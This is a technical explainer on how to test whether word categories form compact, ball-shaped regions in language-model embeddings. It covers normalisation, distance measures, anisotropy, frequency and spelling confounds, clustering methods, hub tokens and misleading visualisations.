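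Words with several senses are harder to deal with. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) estimated that a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's hidden states, on average, in every layer of GPT-2, BERT and an older model called ELMo. Words such as "the" and "of" varied more than almost any others, so dictionary senses were not the main cause of this variation.

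A test on token embeddings should favour words with one dominant sense, such as "sparrow". For a word like "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, a researcher can collect hidden states from sentences that make the sense clear. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences. Averaging reduces the effect of any one sentence, but it mixes the word's senses unless the researcher first sorts the sentences by sense.

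### What layer normalisation does to a ball

Most language models rescale a vector before each layer reads it. GPT-2 does so with layer normalisation, which turns the vector (1, 7, 7, 9) into a new one as follows:

1. Subtract the mean of the vector's own numbers. The mean is 6, which leaves (−5, 1, 1, 3).
2. Divide by the standard deviation of the numbers. It is 3, which gives (−1.67, 0.33, 0.33, 1).
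3. Multiply each number by a learned factor, called the gain, and add a learned constant.

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that after the second step, every vector has a length of exactly √d, which is 2 in this example. The vector (2, 14, 14, 18) is twice as long as the original but gives the same result. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use RMSNorm, which skips the first step and divides by the root mean square of the numbers. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes this as moving each vector straight towards or away from the origin until it reaches a sphere of radius √d.

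One objection to looking for balls at all is that a model responds more to a vector's direction than to its position. Take the ball of radius 1.41 around (4, 4) that contained the invented vectors for "robin", "sparrow" and "eagle". RMSNorm turns (4, 4) into (1, 1), but it does the same to (40, 40), which is 51 units from the ball's centre. A layer that reads only the normalised vectors can't distinguish the two points. It can respond only to a range of directions, and the directions that pass through this ball are those within 14.5 degrees of its centre's direction. In the original space, these directions form a cone with its tip at the origin. After normalisation, they form a cap on the sphere. The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, unless all its factors are the same size.

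The objection is much stronger for the empty space inside a ball than for the tokens themselves. Nearly all of GPT-J's token embeddings are about 2 units from the origin, and normalisation makes them all 64 units long before the gain is applied. This multiplies nearly every embedding by about 32, so the distances between tokens keep almost the same proportions. But the centre of the 50 hypothetical birds with a cosine similarity of 0.2 would be only about 0.93 units from the origin, and normalisation would push it out to the same sphere as the birds. Any test that moves a vector to the middle of a ball has to allow for this.

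Length still matters in several places. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the token embedding before normalising the sum, so position affects a longer token embedding less. Each layer adds its output to the unnormalised vector, and the same output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. At the end, the model normalises the last hidden state but not the unembedding vectors, so if two unembedding vectors point in the same direction and one is twice as long, its score is always twice as far from zero.

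### Four ways to measure distance

For vectors of equal length, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order. If the length is R, the squared distance is 2R² × (1 − cosine similarity), so a ball centred on a point on the sphere contains the same tokens as a spherical cap centred on that point.

Euclidean distance depends on how far the vectors spread, while cosine similarity depends on the origin they are measured from. Centring subtracts the overall centroid from every vector. This moves all the points together, so Euclidean distances stay the same, but it changes the angles between vectors and therefore their cosine similarities.

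Whitening goes further. After centring, it rotates the axes so that they line up with the directions in which the vocabulary varies most, next most and so on, known as principal components. It then divides the coordinates along each axis by their standard deviation. The vocabulary now has the same variance in every direction, and its coordinates are uncorrelated. (Whitening based on unembedding vectors also underlies the causal inner product, a measure designed to put concepts that can vary independently at right angles.)

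Suppose that a small model has an overall centroid of (4, 1), that its vectors have standard deviations of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and that the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The token "trout" is at (6, 3). With these invented vectors, each measure picks a different nearest neighbour:

| Word | Vector | Euclidean distance from "trout" | Cosine similarity | Cosine similarity after centring | Euclidean distance after whitening |
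|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (7, 2) | **1.41** | 0.983 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| salmon | (4, 2) | 2.24 | **1.000** | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| pike | (8, 5) | 2.83 | 0.995 | **1.00** | 2.06 |
| carp | (3, 3) | 3.00 | 0.949 | 0.32 | **0.75** |

"Salmon" has the highest cosine similarity to "trout" because the two are in the same direction from the origin. Relative to the overall centroid, "trout" is at (2, 2) and "pike" is at (4, 4), so "pike" is now in the same direction as "trout". Whitening shrinks the distance between "carp" and "trout" from 3 to 0.75 because they differ only along the first axis, where the vocabulary is widely spread.

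Whitening can make a category look round even if it was not round originally, because a ball in the whitened space is usually an ellipsoid in the original one. If a researcher whitens a category's vectors using that category's own spread, the result will look equally wide in every direction it occupies, whatever its original shape.

### A shared offset and a few dominant dimensions

The choice of distance measure matters in practice because word vectors can share a sizeable offset from the origin and vary much more along a few dimensions than along the rest. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found both distortions in word2vec, GloVe and similar word vectors. The mean vector's length was between about one-sixth and one-half of the average word vector's length. After they subtracted the mean vector, around 10 of the 300 dimensions still held much more of the variation than the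 rest.

They then removed the offset and the top two or three principal components, and tested whether a clustering program could sort words into categories. On one set of categories, the share of words sorted correctly rose from 72% to 82% for word2vec but stayed at 87% for GloVe. In their three tests of this kind, the correction sometimes made no difference but never made the clusters worse.

The offset is much smaller in the token embeddings of some recent models. Shravan reports that two random tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M, 0.13 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.02 in Qwen3-32B and 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3. GPT-J's offset implies a value of about 0.75. In GPT-OSS-120B, the average is only 0.05 even though the overall centroid is 22 units from the origin, which suggests that the token embeddings are simply very long. Shravan calls this model by far the most anisotropic of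 the six because of that distance. Centring may therefore change the results greatly for GPT-J but hardly at all for DeepSeek-V3.

Hidden states can have high cosine similarity even when the words are unrelated. Ethayarajh found an average of about 0.6 between random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, rising to almost 1 in the last layer. Averages are also high in more recent models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports averages above 0.85 in the middle layers of every model it examined, from five families, although one model also had a dip to 0.57. In such a layer, a cosine similarity of 0.8 between the hidden states of "robin" and "sparrow" would be little evidence that the two words are related.

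Timkey and van Schijndel traced much of this similarity to between one and five "rogue" dimensions. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions contributed 97% of the average cosine similarity. When they removed them, the new similarities explained only 23% of the variation in the old ones, so the ranking of neighbours changed substantially. The same removal made almost no difference to GPT-2's token embeddings, where the new similarities explained 99.6% of the variation.

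Centring alone didn't fix GPT-2's last layer, because the rogue dimensions also vary much more than the others. Standardisation worked best. It subtracts the mean and divides each dimension by its standard deviation but, unlike whitening, doesn't rotate the axes. This brought similarities closer to human judgements in nearly every layer of the four models.

However, rogue dimensions can be useful to a model. Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting them to zero barely changed GPT-2's predictions, but *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that most of the newer models it tested use similar dimensions to help predict frequent words. Removing them may show meaning more clearly but leave out something the model uses.

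Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, offers a quick way to check whether another measure is likely to work better than cosine similarity. Parupudi compared 19 measures on sentence vectors from 19 models and calculated the share of each model's variance that came from its most variable dimension. In the ten models where this share was below 1%, the best alternative to cosine similarity improved the correlation with human labels by only 0.001 on average. In the other nine, the average improvement was 0.055, and the best alternatives were measures that limit the influence of a few large values, such as those that compare the rank order of the coordinates. Because the 1% threshold comes from sentence vectors, it is only a rough guide for single tokens.

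### Frequency

A category can also look compact because its members are about equally common. The top two principal components that Mu and Viswanath removed were closely related to word frequency. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) tracked token embeddings during training and found that their arrangement increasingly reflected frequency rank. Only the hundred or so most common words lost all trace of their random starting vectors.

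The length of a vector can also depend on the token's frequency, but differently in the input and output tables. Lopardo and colleagues found that, early in the training of an untied OLMo-1B, the input vectors all had similar lengths. The output vectors were longer for more frequent tokens, up to about 10,000 occurrences, but shorter again for the most common tokens. Normalising the length doesn't remove all information about frequency, since Kamoda and colleagues could still read a token's frequency from GPT-2's embeddings after layer normalisation.

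Words for colours and small numbers are mostly common, while most tokens are rare. Comparing these words with random tokens could therefore lead us to mistake an effect of frequency for an effect of meaning. Comparing them with other common words would be fairer.

The centre of the vocabulary depends on whether words are weighted by frequency. The overall centroid counts "the" and "isotropy" once each, although "the" is more than a million times as common in English. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) instead weighted each word by its frequency and tested how well GloVe matched human ratings of sentence similarity. GloVe scored 46 originally, 45 with ordinary centring and 52 with weighted centring. Ordinary whitening raised the score to 52, and weighted whitening raised it to 67. This test favours weighting because sentences consist largely of common words. A list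 of bird names counts each name once, so the ordinary centroid is still a reasonable starting point, but a result that depends on which centroid is used is fragile.

### Spelling

Token embeddings also contain information about letters. In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, MW and JB trained a linear probe for each letter. Each probe is a direction in the embedding space learned from labelled examples. They guessed each token's first letter by finding the probe with the highest cosine similarity to its embedding, and were right for 98.7% of the 46,893 tokens made up of English letters. The 2,132 tokens closest in direction to the "S" probe all began with that letter. Other probes could detect capital letters, leading spaces and endings such as "ing".

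Newer models seem to store spelling less simply. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, could not read letters from token embeddings with linear probes, so they trained small neural networks instead. These identified the first letter more than 80% of the time in Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5, but did worse on later letters and much worse on the Amber model. Part of the difference from GPT-J may come from the tests, since Hiraoka and Inui scored their probes on tokens held out of training, while MW and JB scored theirs on the whole set.

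Similar spelling can easily be mistaken for similar meaning. Country names all begin with a capital letter, so they need to be compared with other capitalised words, such as surnames, and not only with words like "chair" and "running". A shared writing system can cause the same problem. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes compact groups of tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B that consist mostly of Korean characters but have little meaning in common.

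Matching the comparison words for spelling is more reliable than subtracting the spelling directions before testing for a ball. Subtraction may not work, because GPT-J still output the correct first letter of a token about 94.5% of the time after MW and JB removed the direction for that letter from the token's embedding.

### A recommended default and its checks

A reasonable first test uses the token embeddings of a model with separate input and output tables. It includes only single-token words, each in one form and most with one sense. The researcher subtracts the overall centroid, so that a shared offset can't make unrelated words look similar, and leaves out under-trained tokens very close to the centroid. The remaining vectors are rescaled to length 1, so that Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same neighbours. This is preferable to whitening, which stretches some directions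 more than others and would interfere with any later test of roundness.

Rescaling does discard the distances from the overall centroid, so the first check is to repeat the test without it. Each of the other checks also changes one thing at a time:

| Change | What it suggests if the birds no longer stand out |
|---|---|
| Keep the original lengths after centring | The birds share a range of directions but do not fit a ball |
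| Use the unembedding vectors | The region belongs to the input table and not to the model's predictions |
| Remove the top principal components, about one for every 100 dimensions, or whiten using the whole vocabulary | A few dominant directions held the birds together |
| Use a frequency-weighted centroid | The result depends on where the centre of the vocabulary is placed |
| Compare with words matched for frequency, first letter, capital letters and script | Frequency or spelling explains the region |

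For hidden states, the researcher should change the default by standardising each dimension separately for every layer, using sentences that make the word's meaning clear, and never putting the word first in the text. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, so "robin" and "chair" would look almost identical there.

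## Finding clusters without naming the categories first

A researcher can let an algorithm divide the whole vocabulary into groups and then look for one that consists of birds, rather than starting from a list of bird names. This can reveal groupings that nobody thought to look for. But clustering algorithms return groups from any data, even random points, so the groups need further checks before they count as evidence for the conjecture.

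### How k-means works

K-means is one of the simplest and most widely used clustering algorithms. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm does the rest:

1. Pick k starting centres, for example k tokens chosen at random.
2. Assign every token to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the centroid of the tokens assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no token changes cluster.

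With k = 2, the algorithm can be run on five invented vectors: "robin" (3, 4), "sparrow" (4, 3), "eagle" (5, 5), "nest" (5, 4) and "chair" (4, −3). The starting centres are "eagle" and "sparrow". At first, "nest" joins "eagle", while "robin" and "chair" join "sparrow". The centres move to (5, 4.5) and (3.67, 1.33). "Robin" is now closer to the first centre, so it switches clusters. The centres then move to (4.33, 4.33) and (4, 0), and "sparrow" switches too. The algorithm stops with "chair" in one cluster and the other four words in the other.

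Each step reduces the total squared distance between the tokens and their centres. With k = 3, the total is smallest when "robin" is grouped with "sparrow", "eagle" is grouped with "nest", and "chair" is on its own. The data has no gap between "eagle" and the other birds, so k-means separates them only because it has to return three clusters.

K-means also divides the space into flat-walled cells, like the regions around Gärdenfors's prototypes, and assigns every token to one, however far the token is from the centre. Because it minimises squared distance, it favours compact clusters of similar width, so it tends to split long clusters and to assign the edge of a wide cluster to a narrow neighbour. For example, points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10 have no clusters, but k-means with k = 2 will place centres at 2.5 and 7.5. Compact clusters from k-means are therefore not evidence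 that the vocabulary consists of compact regions.

*Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* concludes that its k-means clusters are real, but it relies on a test that k-means can hardly fail. The test compares each token's similarity to its own cluster's centroid with its average similarity to all the other centroids. The difference was positive in all 11 models. However, k-means assigns tokens to their nearest centroid, which makes a positive difference likely. Even randomly chosen groups would pass, because each token is part of its own group's mean.

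The same paper's more informative finding is that tokens were closer to their own centroid without being close to each other. A real category could look like this in thousands of dimensions, where the 50 hypothetical birds were 0.90 from their centre but 1.26 apart.

The contents of the clusters depend heavily on k, the number of clusters. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives examples from the unembedding vectors of the model OLMoE-1B-7B. With 10 clusters, one consisted of word stems such as "analys" and "correl". With 50, one consisted of three-digit numbers, and with 1,000, one consisted of economic terms. With 5,000, one was about bees and included "bee", "bees", "Bee", "Honey" and the fragment "hone". In these examples, the large clusters group tokens by what kind of text they are, and themes as narrow as bees appear only with thousands of clusters.

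### The strange tokens nearest to the centres

In the best-known clustering of this kind, described in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) ran k-means on the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J. (Watkins later wrote about GPT-J's two shells as mwatkins.) Most of the clusters had a recognisable theme, at least in part, and many reappeared when Rumbelow and Watkins restarted the algorithm from different random centres.

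To see what each cluster was about, the researchers looked up the token nearest to its centre. They kept finding the same few tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which were unrelated to the clusters and usually didn't belong to them. Models also responded incorrectly to these tokens. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

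Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain that such tokens arise because developers usually build a tokeniser from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection, such as a prolific user's name on a web forum, gets its own token but may hardly ever appear in the model's training text. Land and Bartolo looked for these under-trained tokens by ranking the tokens in each model's vocabulary by signs of little training, such as an unusually short input vector. They then tested the top 2% with prompts that should have made the model repeat the token, and counted a token as confirmed under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%.

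They confirmed 67 such tokens in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and 200 in GPT-J, which uses the same tokeniser but different training text. GPT-NeoX 20B had only 10, probably because its developers built the tokeniser from the model's training data. The problem persists in newer models, with 556 confirmed tokens in Llama 3 8B.

Rumbelow and Watkins found that most of these tokens were close to the overall centroid in the smallest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, which explains why the tokens were nearest to so many cluster centres. In GPT-2 XL, the tokens tended to be as far from the centroid as possible.

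Land and Bartolo's account of training explains part of this. When a model has separate input and output tables, a token that never occurs in the training text gets no training signal in the input table. Its vector stays at its small starting length, or shrinks towards zero if training uses weight decay, which continually makes the numbers in a model smaller. GPT-J has separate tables, but its strange tokens are near the overall centroid, which is 1.718 from the origin, rather than near zero. This would fit the guess that someone added the same vector to every row when converting the model, because rows close to zero would have ended up close to that vector.

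With a shared table, every training step still adjusts the vector of an unseen token to make that token less likely as the next word. One commenter under Rumbelow and Watkins's original post argued that the clustering results were therefore an artefact of GPT-2's shared table and would not carry over to GPT-3. Another pointed out that GPT-J has the same tokens but separate tables. Since the strange tokens are close to GPT-J's overall centroid too, sharing can't be the only cause. Sharing also doesn't determine where the tokens end up, because the smallest GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL each use a shared table but have them in opposite places.

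The objection still matters for the clusters that do make sense, because GPT-2's shared table mostly reflects how the model predicts words.

### Communities in a graph of neighbours

Khatir and colleagues turned the vocabulary into a graph that links each token to its nearest neighbours. They then looked for communities, which are groups of tokens with many links among themselves and few to the rest. This let them avoid choosing the number of clusters.

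Their method begins by finding each token's n nearest neighbours by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. It then gives each link a weight between 0 and 1, using a formula from UMAP, a program for drawing maps of high-dimensional data:

weight(i, j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here d(i, j) is the distance from token i to its neighbour j, and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. σᵢ is the value that makes the weights of i's links add up to log₂(n). The graph is "fuzzy" because two tokens can be neighbours to a greater or lesser degree.

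Suppose n = 4 and the neighbours of "robin" are at distances of 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70. The weights have to add up to log₂(4) = 2, which makes them 1, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.17. Now suppose a rare token's four nearest neighbours are farther away, at 0.80, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.84. They get the same weights. Khatir and colleagues did this deliberately, to find groups in both crowded and sparse parts of the space, but it means the graph no longer records how far apart the tokens are.

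The next step divides the graph into communities with as high a modularity as possible. Modularity is the share of the total link weight that falls inside communities, minus the share that would fall there if the links were random:

Q = (1/2m) × Σ (Aᵢⱼ − sᵢsⱼ/2m)

The sum runs over all pairs of tokens in the same community. Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between tokens i and j, sᵢ is the total weight of i's links, and m is the total weight of the links in the graph.

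Suppose "robin", "sparrow" and "crane" are all linked to each other, as are "hoist", "pulley" and "winch", and one more link joins "crane" to "hoist". All seven links have a weight of 1. If each trio is a community, six of the seven links are inside communities, a share of 0.857. With random links, half of the weight would be inside communities, so the modularity is 0.857 − 0.5 = 0.357. Putting all six words in one community gives a modularity of 0.

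Checking every possible division of 30,000 tokens would be impossible, so Khatir and colleagues used a shortcut called the Louvain method:

1. Put each token in its own community.
2. Move each token to the neighbouring community that raises the modularity most, and continue until no move raises it.
3. Treat each community as a single point, add up the links between communities, and repeat the process.

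They limited the merging in step 3 to one or two rounds because each later round depends less on the original distances. To get finer groups, they built a new graph inside each community, reducing n from 100 neighbours down to 6.

| Neighbours per token | Albert | T5 | GloVe | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 75 | 133 | 115 | 207 | 23 |
| 50 | 1,058 | 1,203 | 1,157 | 844 |
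| 25 | 4,442 | 4,551 | 3,521 | 6,044 |
| 12 | 7,718 | 8,137 | 6,237 | 18,644 |
| 6 | 8,626 | 9,407 | 7,200 | 32,535 |
| Tokens in vocabulary | 30,000 | 32,000 | 25,869 | 128,256 |

(For GloVe, they used only words that are also in Albert's vocabulary.)

The table shows no natural number of concepts. The researcher no longer chooses k, but the choice of n, the number of neighbours, has much the same effect. In Albert, the average community shrinks from 226 tokens at n = 75 to 3.5 at n = 6. Many of the smallest communities probably contain forms of one word. In T5, whose vocabulary is case-sensitive, 80% of the tokens with variants differing only in capitalisation were in the same community as those variants at n = 6.

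### What the communities contain

The broadest communities were classes such as names, adverbs and word fragments. Finer divisions included plants, animals, car brands, colours and currencies. Khatir and colleagues checked names and places against public databases. In Albert, the average precision (the share of a community's tokens that belong to its category) was 0.81 with 75 neighbours and 0.76 with 50 or 25.

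Precision varied a lot between communities. In Albert, 80% of the tokens in the community for places in the United States were correct, compared with 41% for Germany. Part of the difference comes from the databases, which don't list multi-word places as single tokens and omit some spellings.

Selection also inflates the results for names. At the finer levels, Khatir and colleagues counted a community as names only if at least 70% of its tokens were among the 1,000 most popular names of some country, and then labelled it with a country that matched it well. Any community that passes this filter must have high precision for names, so the match with a particular country is a better test. That match was 0.73 for a community of 211 American and British first names and 0.56 for one of 39 Indian first names.

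They did not measure recall, the share of a category that ends up in its community, because the databases contain far more names than any vocabulary. This leaves enclosure untested. The communities they list for Llama 3 suggest that it would fail for a category as broad as first names, which are spread over at least 11 communities divided by gender and region. At the broader levels in Albert, several communities mix people and places from one part of the world. (Whether clusters match the categories that people use needs a test that starts from those categories.)

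The number communities had an internal order. Khatir and colleagues counted a number as ordered if it was among the n nearest neighbours of both the number before it and the number after it:

| Community | Share ordered, n = 3 | Share ordered, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 100–262 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 263–300 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 300–400 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Above 400 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Years, 1816–2021 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

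They also report a strict version with n = 1, in which the years scored 0.86. The definition as stated can't produce that score. The single nearest neighbour of 1951 cannot be both 1950 and 1952, so at most about half of the numbers in a sequence could pass. The calculation may have allowed one neighbour on each side.

The order is convincing, but it fits poorly with the idea of a ball. If each year is next to the years before and after it, as 1950 is to 1949 and 1951, the years form something like a chain. A chain, a ring or a crescent makes an excellent graph community because neighboring points are strongly linked, even if other points in the group are far apart.

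Communities are therefore good evidence of closeness, since their members are among each other's nearest neighbours, but the method can't show a region's shape or radius. Khatir and colleagues did not try to measure compactness. They argue that distances between clusters are unreliable because the embeddings may not follow Euclidean geometry, and that concepts have vague boundaries.

Different models give tokens many of the same neighbours. For each token that two models share, Khatir and colleagues calculated the fraction of its nearest neighbours that were the same in both. With three neighbours, the average was 0.79 for the two largest T5 models, 0.64 for Llama3-70B and T5-11B, and 0.55 for Albert-XXL and Llama3-3B. Chance would give almost 0. Llama3-70B has separate input and output embedding tables, so its agreement with T5-11B makes it unlikely that using one table for both produces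 all of this structure. Some of the agreement must come from variants such as "run" and "Run", which are close together in most models. With 50 neighbours, where such variants matter less, agreement fell to 0.47 for Llama3-70B and T5-11B and to 0.27 for Llama3-70B and Llama3-3B.

### Replacing a community's vectors

Khatir and colleagues also changed the embeddings, which bears on whether a token's position within its community carries meaning. In one experiment, they gave every token in a community the same vector, the community's centroid, so names such as "James", "John" and "Alex" became identical at the input. They then trained Albert further on standard language tests. Its score on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 0.827 to 0.849. Most other scores stayed the same or rose, but a few fell.

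Another experiment replaced each vector in the communities of Indian and Pakistani names with a random point from a Gaussian cloud. The cloud had the same mean as the names but 0.7 times their standard deviation, so the new points would have been about 70% as far from the centre as the real names. After further training to label parts of speech, the altered models gave the same label as the unaltered ones for 90% to 94% of words.

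Points between the tokens therefore seem to be usable inputs. But both experiments trained the models after the change, so the models could have learned what the new vectors meant during that training. A stricter test of whether these points already have meaning would keep the rest of the model unchanged.

### Telling clusters from artefacts

The easiest check is to rerun k-means from different random centres. If it divides the vocabulary differently each time, the clusters reflect the starting points. The adjusted Rand index measures agreement between two runs by counting the pairs of tokens that both runs put together or both keep apart. It is 1 for identical results and about 0 for chance agreement. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) found agreement far above chance for GPT-2's token embeddings, although it fell as k increased. Stability is necessary but not sufficient for showing that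 clusters are distinct, since k-means may cut a long cloud with no gaps at nearly the same places every time.

The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For each token, a is its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so 1 means complete separation and 0 means none. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) reports scores of only 0.003 to 0.075 for token embeddings divided into 8 to 256 clusters, and does not treat them as evidence of well-separated clusters.

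But low scores don't refute the conjecture. The hypothetical birds, 1.26 apart and 1.41 from unrelated words, would have a silhouette score of only 0.11, even though a ball could separate them from those words almost perfectly. A score should be judged by whether it is higher than it would be for a cloud without clusters.

Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, explains how to make such comparisons. The most important one compares the real vectors with an artificial Gaussian cloud that has the same mean and covariance. Covariance records how far the vectors spread in each direction, so the artificial cloud is stretched in the same way but has no clusters. The researcher generates several clouds, calculates the same statistic for each cloud and for the real vectors, and takes the real value seriously only if it is at least about three standard deviations from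 the average value for the clouds.

Two further comparisons help to find the cause of a difference:

| Comparison data | What stays the same | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud with the same covariance | The spread in every direction | Clusters, gaps and curves |
| Each coordinate shuffled separately among the words | The range of values in each coordinate | Relations between coordinates |
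| Vectors trained on text with its words shuffled | Word frequencies and the training method | The contexts in which words occur |

Quigley applied these comparisons to the older GloVe and word2vec vectors. One statistic, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many directions the points around a typical word spread in. It was 26 to 27 for the real vectors and 61 to 71 for the Gaussian clouds. Vectors trained on shuffled text showed at most 13% of the corresponding gap, so most of the gap came from the contexts in which words occur. Word vectors therefore have local structure that the Gaussian clouds lack, but a low intrinsic dimension is not itself evidence that concepts occupy spherical regions.

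Words in a tight cluster do not necessarily share a meaning, so a search for the most ball-like regions may find other patterns before it finds concepts. In the widely used GloVe and word2vec vectors that Quigley tested, the tightest clusters came from repeated formats in the training text, such as standard phrases in news stories and lists of athletes, or from words of similar frequency. In vectors that Quigley trained on Wikipedia, only two of eight clusters corresponded to a topic.

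### Hubs

*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) defines a hub as a point that is among the nearest neighbours of many others. In data with hubs, most points are among the nearest neighbours of few or no others. Hubs can arise from high-dimensional geometry alone. Quigley found that, with vectors rescaled to length 1, the largest hubs in GloVe and word2vec were about as large as those in the matching Gaussian clouds.

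Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that GPT-J's strange tokens seemed to be closer to everything than anything else was. These tokens are hubs because they lie almost at the overall centroid. Ordinary tokens are about 1 unit from the centroid and 1.42 from each other, so a strange token is only about 1 unit from all of them. It is closer to "robin" than any bird whose cosine similarity with "robin", measured from the centroid, is below 0.5.

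The problem also affects recent models. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, removed the shortest tenth of the token embeddings from 11 models. In Qwen 3.8-27B, one of these short vectors had been the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the remaining tokens, and removing them cut one estimate of the model's intrinsic dimension from 754 to 74. The estimate fell by more than 40% in eight of the 11 models, whereas removing a random tenth raised it slightly.

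Some of these short vectors are trained. The short vectors included those of all 36 under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo's method confirmed in Pythia-6.9B, but in two smaller Pythia models the short vectors moved as far from their starting positions during training as the other vectors did. Researchers should therefore identify hubs by counting how often each token appears among other tokens' neighbours, rather than only excluding known strange tokens.

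Rescaling all vectors to length 1 removed most of the distortion in Quemy's data without deleting anything. This works when the hub is near the origin. In GPT-J, a token at the overall centroid would still be a hub after rescaling, because its cosine similarity with every ordinary token, measured from the origin, would be about 0.86, compared with only 0.75 between two unrelated ordinary tokens. Subtracting the overall centroid from every vector before rescaling solves this.

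The shortest vectors are still worth checking. GLM-4.7 has 485 that are almost zero and all point in the same direction, so rescaling puts them all at a single point. Quemy estimated the model's intrinsic dimension at 90 with rescaling alone, and at 17 after also removing the shortest tenth of the vectors.

A hub can connect otherwise unrelated communities in a neighbour graph, and it can look like the most typical member of a cluster in k-means. A cluster is more credible if it still appears after the researcher removes the hubs and reruns the algorithm.

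### Why a map of the clusters can mislead

Papers often illustrate clusters with a two-dimensional map in which each concept appears as a compact, separate group of points. UMAP and t-SNE, the most common programs for this, are designed to place tokens so that neighbours in the original space are also neighbours on the page. They can't preserve all the distances, because at most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance apart, compared with 4,097 in a 4,096-dimensional space.

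Both programs also adjust for how crowded each token's surroundings are, as in the example where "robin" and an isolated token received identical link weights. A loose group can therefore look as compact as a tight one, so a group's width on the map is a poor measure of the region's radius.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which all the points are nearly the same distance apart, yet the t-SNE map shows two obvious clusters. Token embeddings are particularly at risk of this because most of the distances between them are also nearly equal. The map can also hide clusters. In another example, data that divide easily into two clusters, apart from one deliberately placed point, appear as a single blob.

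Earlier research proved that t-SNE preserves round, well-separated clusters. If concepts occupied such clusters, a t-SNE map would show separate groups of points. But other data can produce the same groups, so they don't show that concepts occupy spherical regions.

Because these maps lose information, Khatir and colleagues searched for communities in the original space and used UMAP only for illustration. But they also point out that places and names on their map of Albert run roughly from Japan on one side to Europe and the United States on the other, and suggest that the embeddings may capture geography. To test that, they would need to compare distances between the original vectors with distances on the globe. Compactness also needs to be tested in the original space. A researcher can compare the distances between a cluster's members with those between random tokens of similar frequency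 and spelling.

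## Testing whether a known category fits inside a ball

To test whether a ball can enclose a whole category, a researcher can start with a list of words that people count as birds, fit a ball to some of them, and check whether it contains the rest and excludes everything else. Finding a group of mostly birds with a clustering algorithm doesn't show whether a ball would enclose them all. Erk's 2009 experiment with verbs used a similar method, but its regions did not have to be round.

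### Choosing the words

Psychologists have published lists of this kind since the 1970s. These category norms record which items people put in a category and often how good an example each one is, known as its typicality. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised three well-known sets, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg:

| Norms | Items | Categories | What people rated | Examples |
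|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosch, 1973 | 48 | 8 | Typicality | "Robin" is a typical bird, "bat" an atypical one |
| Rosch, 1975 | 552 | 10 | Typicality | "Orange" is a typical fruit, "squash" less so |
| McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 | 449 | 18 | Typicality and membership | "Dress" is typical clothing, "bandaid" less so |

Shani and colleagues count 1,049 items in 34 categories altogether, although the categories in the three sets add up to 36.

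A list of birds may include non-members such as "bat", so a researcher can't treat every item on it as a member. But "bat" is still useful for testing the ball, because it resembles the members without being one. The test can also use other animals, such as "trout" and "squirrel", and words that often occur alongside birds, such as "nest" and "feather". A ball that excludes "invoice" but includes "nest" and "feather" contains words related to birds rather than only birds. Words that people disagree about, such as "squash" as a fruit, are best scored separately, since either answer could be right.

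### Fitting and scoring the ball

Suppose the researcher has 40 birds and 200 near non-members, all single tokens. The test then has five steps:

1. Divide the birds at random into 20 for finding the centre, 10 for setting the radius and 10 for the final test.
2. Average the vectors of the first 20 to get the centre.
3. Measure how far each of the next 10 is from the centre, and use the largest distance as the radius.
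4. Count how many of the last 10 birds and how many of the non-members are inside the ball.
5. Repeat with many other random divisions and average the results.

The radius should be set using different birds from those used to compute the centre. The birds used for the centre are slightly nearer to their own mean than unseen birds are, so they would make the radius too small.

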